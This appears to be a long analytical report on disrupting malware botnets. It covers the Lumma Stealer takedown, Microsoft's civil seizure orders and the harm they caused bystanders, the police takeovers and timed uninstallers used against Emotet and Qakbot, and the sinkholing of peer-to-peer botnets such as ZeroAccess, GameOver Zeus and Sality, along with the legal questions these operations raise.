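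*Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that Microsoft found more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma between 16 March and 16 May 2025. Microsoft sued in Georgia on 13 May and used the resulting court order to seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains. At the same time, the Justice Department seized Lumma's central command structure and disrupted the marketplaces that sold the malware. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 domains to its sinkholes.

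*Back to Business*, by the security company Trend Micro, summarises an account that the developer posted on a criminal forum on 24 May. He confirmed the loss of nearly 2,500 domains but said that his main server was in a country where the police could not seize it. He said they had broken in through its remote management system and twice wiped every disk, including the backups, but that his team had since regained access and disabled that system. He had customers to reassure, so his account deserves some suspicion, but Lumma did recover quickly. Trend Micro saw the network growing again within weeks, and attacks on Trend Micro's customers returned to their usual level in June and July. The operators had also reduced their use of Cloudflare, an American company that had hidden the location of their servers, and were using Russian data centres instead.

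The security firm ESET, which helped with the takedown, recorded a far larger effect. Its detections of Lumma fell by 86%, from more than 60,000 between December 2024 and May 2025 to fewer than 9,000 in the next six months. The earlier total averages about 10,000 a month, so one month at that rate would have exceeded ESET's count for the entire later period. That is hard to reconcile with a full recovery by July. The two companies protect different customers, and Trend Micro counted targeted accounts while ESET counted detections. Lumma may have recovered in some places, or through some methods of delivery, and not in others. ESET also saw a steep fall in fake "prove you are human" pages, which had been one of Lumma's main ways of reaching victims.

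Some of Lumma's decline was unrelated to the court order. From late August to October 2025, someone, allegedly competitors, published the passport numbers, bank details and passwords of five people said to run Lumma. Its Telegram accounts were reportedly stolen on 17 September. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* links this campaign to a sharp drop in Lumma's activity in September. Customers moved to two competing products, Vidar and StealC, but Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was rising again by the week of 20 October. Microsoft and European police acted against StealC in June 2026.

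Lumma is still operating, and ESET's view that its "glory days are most likely over" now looks premature. Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* described the malware in early 2026 as "back at scale", after it moved to hosting companies that cooperate less with the police. Muncaster (2026), in *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*, reports data from the intelligence firm Flashpoint that place Lumma among the three most prolific infostealers in the first half of 2026. Infostealers infected 7.4 million devices in that period, 27% more than in the previous six months. Lumma's ranking does not prove that it is as large as it was before May 2025.

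Lumma also has a probable successor, an infostealer called Remus that has circulated since about February 2026. Krejsa and Rubín (2026), in *Remus*, report that it steals the key to a browser's saved passwords by a method they had previously seen only in Lumma. A transitional test version has a build date of 16 September 2025, in the middle of the exposure campaign. Flashpoint's *Remus Stealer* found that the code and control panel are similar to Lumma's and that the three subscription prices, $250, $500 and $1,000, are the same. The developer denies that Remus is Lumma under a new name. The developer has also prepared for another domain seizure, because Remus can look up its servers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which no registrar can delete.

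The four cases compare as follows. The ages are approximate and run from the malware's first appearance to the court action.

| Target | Action | Age | What defenders removed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | February 2010 | 14 months | 277 domains | No recovery, but Kelihos appeared within a year |
| Rustock | March 2011 | 5 years | Servers in seven US cities and fallback domains | No return |
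| Trickbot | October 2020 | 4 years | 120 of 128 known servers | Most prevalent malware in three months of 2021 |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025 | 2.5 years | About 2,300 domains and the central command structure | Rebuilding within weeks, a top-three infostealer in 2026 |

The providers react within minutes or hours, but only once there is an order to serve. In every case the malware had already been active for more than a year, and in most cases for several years. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say Microsoft needs time to map the infrastructure well enough for a disruption to matter.

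### Harm to bystanders

In 2014 Microsoft took legal action against malware whose operators used No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to computers whose internet address keeps changing. Most of No-IP's users were ordinary people and businesses. A court let Microsoft take control of No-IP's domains without first notifying No-IP. Microsoft meant to block the malicious names and let the rest of the traffic through, but the filtering failed. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Lubin and Marinotti, an action against a botnet of 18,000 machines cut off nearly five million legitimate subdomains.

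Hogan-Burney and Ramsey acknowledge the outage, which they call brief, and blame a technical error in carrying out the order. They say Microsoft could not warn the provider because the provider "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action". This defence is weak because Microsoft accepted, when it settled with No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks, in July 2014, that the firm had not knowingly been involved with the malware. A hearing with Vitalwerks present might have established that before anyone lost service.

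Microsoft's June 2013 action against Citadel disrupted the work of other defenders. Citadel was a kit for building botnets that stole banking passwords, and Microsoft acted against more than 1,400 of these botnets, seizing about 4,000 domains. The Swiss researcher who ran the malware-tracking site abuse.ch complained that more than 300 of the domains were his own sinkholes. He estimated that researchers had already taken nearly 1,000 of the seized domains away from criminals. His sinkholes had supplied the addresses of infected machines to Shadowserver, which alerted the networks they were on, and the seizure interrupted those warnings. The judge had little chance of spotting the problem, because a sinkholed domain looks much like a malicious one on a list and the researchers did not know about the case.

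Microsoft now checks its plans with governments, infrastructure companies and trusted researchers before it files, according to Hogan-Burney and Ramsey. That should prevent another Citadel, provided the company knows whom to ask. But the checks are voluntary, and most of them happen outside the court record.

### Are these orders a proper use of the courts?

Legal scholars had mostly welcomed the lawsuits. Hiller, a professor of business law, thought that technical remedies were inadequate on their own and that the number and skill of the attackers had overwhelmed the police. But Lubin and Marinotti, two law professors at Indiana University, object that Microsoft uses temporary orders to achieve permanent results. Such orders are meant to preserve the parties' relative positions until a trial, but with a botnet the temporary order accomplishes the whole takedown, and Microsoft shows little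 interest in what follows.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that injunctions have always been flexible and that many ordinary lawsuits also end without a trial. They say Microsoft pursues the defendants for months and supports its claims with sworn evidence, and that the resulting default judgment is as final as any other. They are right that the relief does not remain temporary. But a default judgment is uncontested, so its finality does not answer the deeper complaint that no opponent ever tests Microsoft's evidence.

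Lubin and Marinotti doubt that judges can do this testing. A court receives a long list of domains and addresses from one side and has few ways to find mistakes in it. They cite the bonds in Microsoft's cases, which ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, as a sign that judges misjudge the risk. Microsoft's side answers that federal judges handle patents on cancer drugs and nuclear physics, that the infrastructure in question serves only criminals, and that a defendant who thinks the bond is too low can argue in court for a larger one. But that option doesn't help the people most likely to need the money, such as No-IP's customers, who were not defendants. Even the largest of those bonds would have come to only five cents for each of the five million subdomains.

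The professors also worry that a private company is making public policy. Microsoft chooses which botnets to attack and when, and its successes may reduce the pressure on Congress to design something better. They want judges to consider a botnet's size, the results of earlier attempts against it and the danger to third parties. Courts could also appoint independent experts, as the US foreign intelligence court does, or at least hear from the hosting companies. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey also favour stronger international institutions, but say that these will take years to build and that victims need relief now. They reject judging each case as a simple success or failure, because even criminals who return have to spend time and money rebuilding.

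That argument is reasonable, and the Trickbot operators' scramble for servers supports it. The argument would be easier to assess if companies had to report the results of their orders, as Lubin and Marinotti propose. Many of the figures now come from the company that asked for the order, often within days of the action, when the numbers look best.

*Civil Takedowns*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also says that courts are improvising, but it argues for more of these cases. It argues that they are rare because one company pays for the investigation and the lawyers while everyone shares the benefit, and because each judge expects different evidence. It proposes a specialised court with standard forms and deadlines. The court would require less proof for quick, reversible measures than for permanent ones. This would make orders faster and open them to smaller companies, but it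 would not by itself protect bystanders. The No-IP seizure was reversible and still cut off millions of hostnames.

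## What did police gain by taking over Emotet and Qakbot?

Microsoft's court orders took servers and domain names away from criminals but left the malware on the victims' machines. Police went further with two large botnets, Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023. They took over the servers and used them to send the infected machines a file that cut them off from the operators and removed the malware. The takeovers gave police evidence and the addresses of hundreds of thousands of victims. They also stopped Emotet for nearly ten months and Qakbot for about three and a half months.

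### Using the botnet's own updates

Investigators first get into the control servers without the operators noticing and study how the malware updates. Then they replace the next update with their own file and lock the operators out. The bots download the file automatically.

Investigators who get inside the operators' real servers may find what the bots require before accepting a file, such as the digital signature that Conficker's opponents lacked.

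The police file can change the addresses in the malware so that it connects to a police server and receives no more commands from the criminals. The file can also uninstall the malware, but this only partly cleans the machine, because any other malware stays on it.

The method used against Emotet was not entirely new, since the FBI had sent commands to Coreflood's bots ten years earlier. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) nevertheless describes it as "unique and new".

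### The Emotet investigation

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole bank logins and grew into a loader that its operators rented to other gangs, including those behind Trickbot and the Ryuk ransomware. It arrived by email, usually in a Word document that installed it once the reader enabled macros, which are small programs inside the document. In 2017 it infected a school district in North Carolina, which lost more than $1.4 million and the use of its network for about two weeks. The FBI began investigating when the district called the bureau's local office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

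The German federal police, the BKA, started their own investigation of Emotet in August 2018, 29 months before the takedown, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). They found some of Emotet's servers in Germany, and data from those led them to others elsewhere in Europe. The Dutch police began their investigation in July 2019 after a warning from the United States.

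Two of the Dutch investigators described their work to Computable, a trade magazine. They had wiretaps on some of the control servers. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who tracked Emotet, signed confidentiality agreements and explained how the malware worked. By April 2020 the investigators had a good map of several hundred servers. Emotet turned out to be three separate botnets, each with its own victims, servers and encryption keys, so taking over one would not have stopped the other two.

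The police could also see companies that were infected with Emotet but not yet with ransomware. Warning them might have alerted the operators, while keeping quiet would have left the companies open to extortion. The police decided to warn them as fast as possible through discreet channels.

In September 2020 the operators made the mistake of moving two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands. Until then the police could only listen in. A Dutch law in force since 2019 lets the police hack into computers in serious cases, but only on Dutch territory. Dozens of experts worked on the break-in, which took place at night, when the operators were less active. If the servers had stayed in Russia, the takeover would probably have been impossible without Russian help.

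### Quarantine and a timed uninstall

On 26 January 2021 police seized 17 servers in Germany and others in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine. The United States, Britain, France and Canada also took part. The Dutch and German police had built replacement servers in advance. They locked the operators out and put their own file where infected machines would look for the next Emotet update. A machine that downloaded the file then contacted police servers instead of the operators'. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that a tracking site listed 98 active Emotet control servers before the action and 20 after it, some of which may already have been under police control.

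How many machines the file reached is less clear. Investigators had collected from the servers the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The day after the takeover, the Dutch prosecution service announced that Emotet was no longer active on the computers of more than a million victims (Openbaar Ministerie, *International police operation LadyBird*, 2021). But in April the BKA spoke of "more than 50,000" systems that now reported to the police, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

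The smaller figure may be closer to the size of the live botnet. The 1.6 million had accumulated over nine and a half months, and many of those machines had probably been offline or clean for some time. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs at the American telecoms company Lumen, reports that Lumen saw about 40,000 Emotet bots on an average day in 2019.

The police file also contained an uninstaller, set to run on 25 April 2021, 89 days after the takeover. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), analysts at the security firm Malwarebytes, analysed it. Each time the program ran, it checked the computer's clock. Before the deadline it behaved much like ordinary Emotet, except that it contacted a police server. After the deadline it deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, tried to move its own file to a temporary folder, and stopped. The first reports gave the date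 as 25 March because the code counted months from zero.

The BKA said it delayed the uninstall because it needed to identify the infected systems, both to secure evidence and so that their owners could clean them completely. An immediate uninstall would have removed the clearest sign that a machine might also contain ransomware or a password stealer.

Nobody knows how many copies the uninstaller removed. The police could count the machines that downloaded their file, but Segura told the security news site Duo that the uninstaller might not have run on all of them. Some antivirus programs may have quarantined the file in the intervening three months, as Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* reports.

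### Emotet returns

On the evening of Sunday 14 November 2021, researchers monitoring Trickbot saw it try to download a file that their software identified as Emotet. They doubted the result at first because the botnet was supposed to be gone, so they checked it by hand. Their blog post (cyber.wtf, 2021) says the file was built about 35 minutes before they first saw it. The file contained the addresses of 20 control servers and disguised its code in the same way as the old Emotet, but used new encryption.

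Trickbot had survived Microsoft's action 13 months earlier, and its operators now lent their bots to Emotet's operators. Many people were surprised because they thought the April uninstall had wiped Emotet out. Cryptolaemus was less surprised because Trickbot had installed Emotet before, and the group said in The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) that "we knew it could be a way to come back". By the next day Emotet was sending its own spam again. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) describes infecting a test computer and watching it try to send more.

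The operators rebuilt their servers faster than their supply of bots. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs saw few bots until the middle of January 2022. By early March it had counted about 130,000 in 179 countries since Emotet's return. It had also counted roughly 200 control servers, compared with more than 300 in May 2019. The bot count averages about 36,000 new bots a month, while the police figure of 1.6 million averages about 167,000. The new Emotet was therefore growing at perhaps a fifth of the old rate, although the two counts come from different methods. The numbers also swung sharply. Just after 4 March the lab could see only 2,855 bots and 36 servers, and a few days later it could see 6,435 and 62.

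Later in 2022 the security company Bitsight identified 339 servers in the outermost layer of Emotet's network, in 47 countries. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* also counts more than 300,000 stolen email logins since March. Emotet had recovered in number of servers, but Bitsight thought it was still growing and testing.

Microsoft may have hurt Emotet more than the takedown did when it began blocking macros in Office documents from the internet in 2022. Macros had been Emotet's main way of infecting computers. Its operators tried shortcut files and other formats but found nothing as effective, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023). After a three-month pause, they resumed in March 2023 and ran three campaigns with slightly different tricks, sending fewer emails each time. ESET reports that the campaigns ended abruptly in April 2023. Police had forced the operators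 to rebuild Emotet from almost nothing, but it was still sending spam more than two years after the takeover.

European participants in the takedown told the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that they had expected Emotet to be back within months. It took almost a year, and "we considered that success", they said. This is a fair standard for a botnet that led to ransomware attacks, because every month without it spares some victims. But nobody has measured how many, and some of Emotet's customers used other loaders instead.

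### Qakbot

One of those loaders was Qakbot, which had also begun as banking malware, in 2007 or 2008. By the first half of 2023, it accounted for nearly a third of the loader activity that the security company ReliaQuest observed. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that US prosecutors linked it to 40 ransomware attacks over 18 months, which cost victims more than $58 million.

The FBI gained access to the online panel that criminals used to monitor and control the Qakbot botnet. Beginning on 25 August 2023, it redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and instructed the bots to download an uninstaller, which had no timer. Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia took part, and together they seized more than 50 servers, 22 of them in the Netherlands according to NL Times' *International operation dismantles Qakbot malware* (2023). The FBI also took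 about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials, which it passed to two websites where people can check whether theirs were stolen.

The Qakbot panel showed more than 700,000 infected computers in the previous year, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says only that these computers appeared to have been infected, though some accounts treat the figure as the number the FBI cleaned. Krebs on Security wrote on the day of the announcement that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. As with Emotet, the larger figure is a year's total, while an uninstaller can reach only machines that are still infected and online.

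On 11 December 2023, 108 days after the operation began, Microsoft saw Qakbot in a new campaign. A small number of emails went to hotels and similar businesses, with a PDF from someone posing as an employee of the US tax authority. The malware was a version Microsoft had not seen before. Researchers kept finding new builds in 2024, and that May Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported attacks that used Qakbot alongside a previously unknown flaw in Windows.

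The first police operation did lasting damage to the Qakbot malware, which did not regain its old position, but much less damage to the people who ran it. In 2025 US prosecutors charged their alleged leader and described how the group had adapted. Its members flooded employees' inboxes with unwanted mail, tricked them into granting access to the company's network, and used that access to deploy ransomware. They no longer needed a large botnet. European and American police acted against Qakbot again in May 2025.

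### What a mass uninstall cannot remove

The operators keep their skills and usually their source code. The Dutch police found backup files on some of Emotet's servers. The criminals could have used these to resume fairly quickly if the police had only shut the servers down. An uninstaller cannot delete copies stored elsewhere. In April 2021 Mariya Grozdanova, an analyst at the security company Redscan, told Duo that Emotet's operators very probably still had copies of the data the police had seized, and that those still free might regroup. They did so seven months later. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, observed that many of their first new emails were replies to real conversations from October 2020. Emotet's operators must have stolen these messages before the takeover and kept them somewhere the police did not reach.

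A botnet's customers also remain after a takedown. The ransomware gang Conti had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks and wanted it back. AdvIntel researchers cited in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* believed that Conti had a large influence on Emotet's return. If so, demand for Emotet's services outlasted the botnet and helped to rebuild it.

Finally, taking over one botnet leaves other gangs' botnets running, often on the same machines. Emotet had installed Trickbot, Qakbot and IcedID for paying customers, and its uninstaller left all three in place. Trickbot could therefore have reinstalled Emotet in November on a computer that had lost it in April. Attacking several allied botnets together would have closed that route. Police tried this in May 2024, when they opened Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign, by attacking several loaders at once, including IcedID and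 Trickbot.

### The law on altering other people's computers

In 2011 the Justice Department sued Coreflood's unknown operators and relied on a temporary restraining order to send commands to the infected computers. The department now uses criminal search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until 2016 a judge could, with few exceptions, issue such a warrant only for devices in the judge's own district. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse website in North Carolina and sent code to the computers of more than 1,300 visitors. Some defendants later convinced courts that the warrant was not valid where their computers were.

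Since the rule changed in December 2016, one warrant can cover devices anywhere in the country if technical means conceal their location or if the victims are in five or more judicial districts. A large botnet nearly always meets the second condition. The Carnegie Endowment lists similar changes in Europe.

| Country | Year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016 | One warrant can cover remote searches in many districts |
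| United Kingdom | 2016 | Police gained wider powers of "equipment interference" against serious crime |
| France | 2016 | Police may remotely enter and manipulate devices in cases of serious and organised crime |
| Germany | 2017, extended 2021 | Police may hack in more types of case, including computer fraud |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Police may secretly enter computers and make data on them inaccessible |

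The Dutch police need a suspected offence that carries at least four years in prison, and their powers widen at eight years.

American prosecutors were careful at first, stressing in their court papers on Emotet that foreign police, not FBI agents, had placed the file on servers abroad. But they also obtained warrants for the computers in the United States that would download it. The FBI then removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in April 2021 and Russian military malware from other devices in 2022. With Qakbot, it sent the uninstaller itself. In June 2026, the Dutch police removed malware from infected WordPress sites in an operation that cleaned 14,971 of them, according to their *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*.

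### Consent, sovereignty and faulty code

Owners of the infected computers usually find out afterwards, if at all. A warrant replaces their consent, but critics doubt that warrants suit these operations. Judges issue warrants so that police can collect evidence for a prosecution, while these operations aim to prevent harm and often have no defendant. Timothy Edgar, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, argues that the operations stretch the idea of a criminal warrant "beyond recognition". Legal scholars add that Rule 41 governs procedure and that the operations might fail in court unless Congress passes a law to support them.

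April Falcon Doss, another lawyer, compared the Exchange servers to private land where a gang has planted bombs that could go off at any time. Few people would want the police to wait for each owner's permission. The comparison is persuasive when the danger is immediate, as it was with the Exchange servers, but it is weaker for Emotet's April uninstall, because by then criminals had not controlled the malware for three months. The police had a different reason to remove Emotet, because as long as it remained, somebody had to keep the police servers secure and running, or another person might take control of the bots.

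Foreign governments can also object that the Dutch police may hack only in the Netherlands, yet the file they left on Dutch servers changed computers all over the world. One defence is that the bots fetched the file from the server themselves, but it still changed computers abroad. Investigators often cannot ask a country's permission beforehand, because they don't know where a machine is until they have reached it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that if other governments stay silent, such operations can gradually become accepted international practice. Western governments might be less willing to accept the practice if Russian or Chinese police used the same reasoning to clean computers in Europe and America.

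The operation against PlugX dealt with this problem better. PlugX is malware used by hackers working for the Chinese state, and one version spread by itself on USB drives. Its operators had abandoned the control server, but the infected machines kept trying to contact it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the server's IP address for $7 and soon saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day connecting to it. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent it to every machine, but instead offered to let each country's authorities decide whether to use it on their own networks. French police began the clean-up in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants that August and had deleted PlugX from about 4,200 American computers by early January 2025. This took much longer than a single worldwide command would have, and machines in countries that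 did not take part stayed infected. The command also couldn't clean the USB drives, so a cleaned machine could be infected again.

The PlugX operation also had a technical advantage. The FBI used a function that PlugX's authors had written, and tested beforehand that it did not affect legitimate files. With Emotet, the police wrote a new program and ran it on computers they had never seen, some of them possibly in hospitals. The program had at least one error. Hasherezade and Segura found that it tried to move its own file and failed. This did no known harm, but another mistake might have. If a faulty uninstaller damaged one machine in a thousand, an operation that reached 700,000 machines would damage 700.

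Police can reduce this risk by testing. Before the FBI cleaned the Exchange servers, an outside expert checked that the method would not affect the servers' normal functions. No general rule requires such a check, however. Microsoft had to post a bond, but it is unclear whether a government would have to pay for damage to a bystander's computer.

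## What can be done when there is no central server?

Police could take over Emotet and Qakbot because both botnets got their updates from servers that investigators could get into. A peer-to-peer botnet may have no such server. Defenders have still cut off several of these networks by filling the bots' address lists with false entries. This worked only because the bots' communication protocols had flaws, and each attack took months or years to prepare.

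### How the bots stay in touch

Each bot keeps a list of the internet addresses of other infected machines, called its peers. A new copy of the malware comes with a starting list. The bot regularly contacts its peers (every 30 seconds in Waledac, every 40 minutes in Sality), drops those that no longer answer, and exchanges addresses with the rest. It also gets new instructions from them.

Most bots are behind a home router or firewall, so they can contact other machines, but no outsider can contact them first. The minority that anyone can reach form the backbone of the network, and the others depend on them for new information.

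Anyone who learns the protocol can join the network, so most operators digitally sign their commands, as Conficker's author did. The Storm botnet of 2007 had no signatures, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make its bots run any program. Signatures do not protect the address lists, however, because a bot cannot securely verify that a peer is a real bot. That would require a central authority to vouch for each machine, which operators choose this design to avoid.

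### Mapping the network

Defenders first need to know which machines belong to the botnet. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, compared two ways of finding out. They studied the eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012, which came from four families: Sality, ZeroAccess, Kelihos and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus. They treated each botnet as a directed graph, in which each machine is a point and an arrow runs from it to every machine on its peer list.

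A crawler asks a reachable bot for its peer list, then asks the machines on that list, and continues until it finds no new ones. It cannot contact bots behind routers, and it misses any machine that is on no bot's list. A sensor is a fake bot that researchers get onto as many peer lists as possible. It then waits for real bots to contact it, including those behind routers. The team put sensors into seven of the botnets, waited three weeks for them to get onto many peer lists, and then compared 24 hours of sensor results with a crawl over the same period.

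In the larger of Sality's two networks, the crawler found 22,351 addresses and the sensor found 912,090, about 41 times as many. A crawler finds few of Sality's bots because each bot shares only one address at a time, and only addresses of reachable machines. In four ZeroAccess networks, whose lists also include machines behind routers, the sensors found only 1.2 to 1.9 times as many addresses as the crawlers. Earlier estimates based on crawling alone may therefore have been far too low for some botnets.

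As with Conficker, counting IP addresses overstated the number of machines. GameOver Zeus gave each infected computer a permanent identifier, and the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses in a day but only about 140,000 identifiers. Up to 25,000 new machines joined the botnet daily, so any map was out of date before the researchers finished it.

### Replacing the peers

Sinkholing such a network aims to leave every live bot with at least one sinkhole on its peer list and no other machine that it can reach. The bots can then contact only the defenders, who have in effect turned the botnet into a centralised one.

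Defenders begin by announcing their sinkholes to the reachable bots, which pass the addresses on to the bots behind routers. The defenders then overwrite or invalidate the remaining entries in the bots' peer lists. A bot behind a router is harder to attack at first, but once it contacts a sinkhole, the sinkhole can send it a list of useless addresses. The sinkholes must keep answering as the protocol requires, or the bots will drop them as dead. Finally, defenders must block any backup channel the bots use when they lose their peers.

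Defenders could also just break the links and leave every bot isolated. The operator would then have no sinkhole to attack, but the defenders would have no record of infected machines and no way back in if something went wrong. Rossow and colleagues considered this a last resort and tested it only on single bots. They built working prototypes of the sinkholing attacks and tried them on the live botnets, with these results:

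| Botnet | How a sinkhole gets onto a list | Entries a defender can replace | Backup channel | Judgement in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Replaces older entries | The whole list at once | A domain leading to other infected machines | Relatively easy, but the protocol changes often |
| ZeroAccess | Replaces older entries | The whole list (version 1) or 16 per message (version 2) | None | Feasible |
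| GameOver Zeus | Sends the bot a request | 10 per message | Fixed addresses, then generated domains | Temporary unless the backup is blocked too |
| Sality | Earns a good reputation | One per internet address | None | Extremely resilient |

Sality's bots scored their peers, raising a peer's score when it answered correctly and lowering it when it failed to answer. Newcomers could displace only peers with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following the protocol strictly, but they couldn't displace the real bots, which had high scores too. The team found that a message with a forged sender address could change the port number (the channel on a machine to which traffic goes) stored for a trusted peer, which made the entry useless. This worked only against reachable bots, and the team found nothing comparable for those behind routers.

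GameOver Zeus automatically blocked addresses that sent too many requests, so defenders had to work slowly. ZeroAccess had no such protection, and in version 2 it took only 16 messages to replace all 256 entries in a bot's peer list. Yet ZeroAccess had existed since 2009, which made it one of the longest-lived families. A botnet can survive for years because its design is strong or because nobody has seriously tried to take it down.

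Rossow and colleagues left out details because they worried that operators would use the findings to strengthen their botnets. Within weeks of publication, the operators of ZeroAccess closed the weakness in half of their network.

### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess installed other programs on its bots, mainly to click on online advertisements and collect the fees. *Lessons learned* (Gibb, 2013), a presentation by an engineer at the security company Symantec, reports that it had between 1.6 and 1.8 million active bots in May 2013. Symantec had begun looking in March for a way to sinkhole it.

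Symantec's plan used the botnet's own announcements of new peers. When a ZeroAccess bot got a new peer's address, it forwarded the address to 16 others, which could each forward it to 16 more, for up to eight rounds, enough in theory to reach more than four billion machines. Symantec would flood the reachable bots with the addresses of its sinkholes. Bots behind routers would pick up these addresses and request peers from the sinkholes. The replies would fill each bot's peer list with a second set of sinkholes and with dummy addresses that pointed back to the bot's own computer. The operators would have no easy way to repair those lists, because an outsider cannot start a connection to a machine behind a router.

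The botnet's operators could repair the other bots by sending the same announcements themselves. Symantec would need a lot of bandwidth to keep its sinkholes on the lists of reachable bots. It had no realistic way to rehearse an attack on a network of this size, and it spent April to June on simulations, a private test network and limited trials on the live botnet.

On 29 June a new version of ZeroAccess began to spread through one of the botnet's two main networks. It no longer accepted the announcements the plan depended on, and it kept a second peer list with room for about 16 million addresses. Symantec (2013) suspected that a report published in May had prompted the change. The company did not name the report, but Rossow and colleagues had presented theirs that month.

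Symantec had planned to act with the police, according to Dark Reading's *Symantec Sinkholes Chunk Of Massive Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013). Instead it started in mid-July with the network that did not yet have the update. In its tests, sinkholing a newly infected computer took five minutes on average. In the week of 17 July, Symantec counted 797,235 active addresses a day and controlled about 460,000 of them, or 58.7% by its own average. That total seems to cover only the network it could still attack. Symantec had probably detached between a quarter and a third of the whole botnet, based on its size in May.

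In December 2013 Microsoft targeted the botnet's income from fraud instead. A federal court in Texas let the company block traffic between American computers and 18 IP addresses used for the fraud, and Microsoft also took over 49 domains (Microsoft, 2013). Europol coordinated police action abroad. These measures left the peer-to-peer network intact. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the operators used it that same week to send new settings to an estimated two million infected machines, and the fraud resumed for a few hours. German police tracked down the new servers in less than a day, Threatpost reported. The operators then sent one more update containing the words "WHITE FLAG".

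Microsoft took this as a surrender. Two weeks after Microsoft filed its case, its lawyer Richard Boscovich wrote in *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag* that the criminals appeared to have abandoned the botnet, and the company asked the court to close the case. But the security company Damballa claimed that 62% of the infrastructure was still usable, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft ZeroAccess botnet crooks raise white flag*.

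The doubters were right that the botnet could return. It was active again from 21 March to 2 July 2014 and resumed on 15 January 2015 (Dell SecureWorks, *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break*, 2015). But it was much smaller than before, with 55,208 addresses over nine days. The operators were using machines that were still infected and had not tried to infect new ones. Lost income or fear of the police seems to have discouraged them from rebuilding, although they could still command the bots.

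### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011. Researchers had routinely tracked and attacked the central servers that earlier versions of Zeus used, and the new design looked like a response to this. It sent stolen banking passwords through infected machines that served as relays, and the relays changed frequently.

Its backup channel made it harder to attack than ZeroAccess. A bot that had received no update for seven days tried a set of addresses built into the malware. If those failed, it generated a list of 1,000 domain names for that week and tried them at random, looking for a new peer list. If defenders had only emptied the peer lists, the bots would have started looking for their operators again after about a week.

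Version C of Conficker generated 50,000 domain names a day, so 1,000 a week was a modest number to block. It was harder to block them while also attacking the peer lists, and to keep both efforts going. Rossow and colleagues had concluded that only a joint effort with several domain registries could succeed for long.

The FBI, foreign police forces and private researchers carried out such an operation at the end of May 2014. They replaced the bots' peers with sinkholes, while US court orders kept the operators from gaining control of the generated domains. The criminals lost control of the botnet, but the alleged administrator remained free and the code still existed.

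In July 2014, little more than a month later, a new variant began to spread by spam. Its developers had removed the peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domains, which made the malware simpler to rebuild but easier to block. The takedown had evidently not stopped the group, or whoever now had its code, but it had deprived them of the large network of bots and the part of the design that had protected it best.

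### Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and it gained a peer-to-peer network in early 2008. At its peak it had infected up to a million machines, which agrees well with measurements from November 2012, when the sensors recorded just over a million addresses in a day across its two networks. The networks had the same operator but used different keys and could not communicate with each other.

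By the summer of 2026, the operator could deliver malware to more than 15,000 machines, about 1.5% of the peak, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, the American security company that did the technical work. For the previous eight years the operator had mainly delivered EggJagger, a program that waits for someone to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. The operator also used the bots to flood websites with traffic. One target, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began, was a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

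Sality had lasted partly because it spread without effort from its operator. Infected program files travelled on USB drives and shared folders and kept creating new bots. But this also prevented the operator from repairing the protocol, as CrowdStrike explains. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it. Figures from 2012 support this, since the newer network had only about a tenth as many addresses as the older one, even though it fixed a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files.

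The operation took place on 31 August 2026. The FBI and the investigative service of the US Defense Department's inspector general worked with CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Europol and the EU's judicial agency, Eurojust, helped coordinate it. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports that Europol had supported work on Sality since 2017 and that the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks before the operation.

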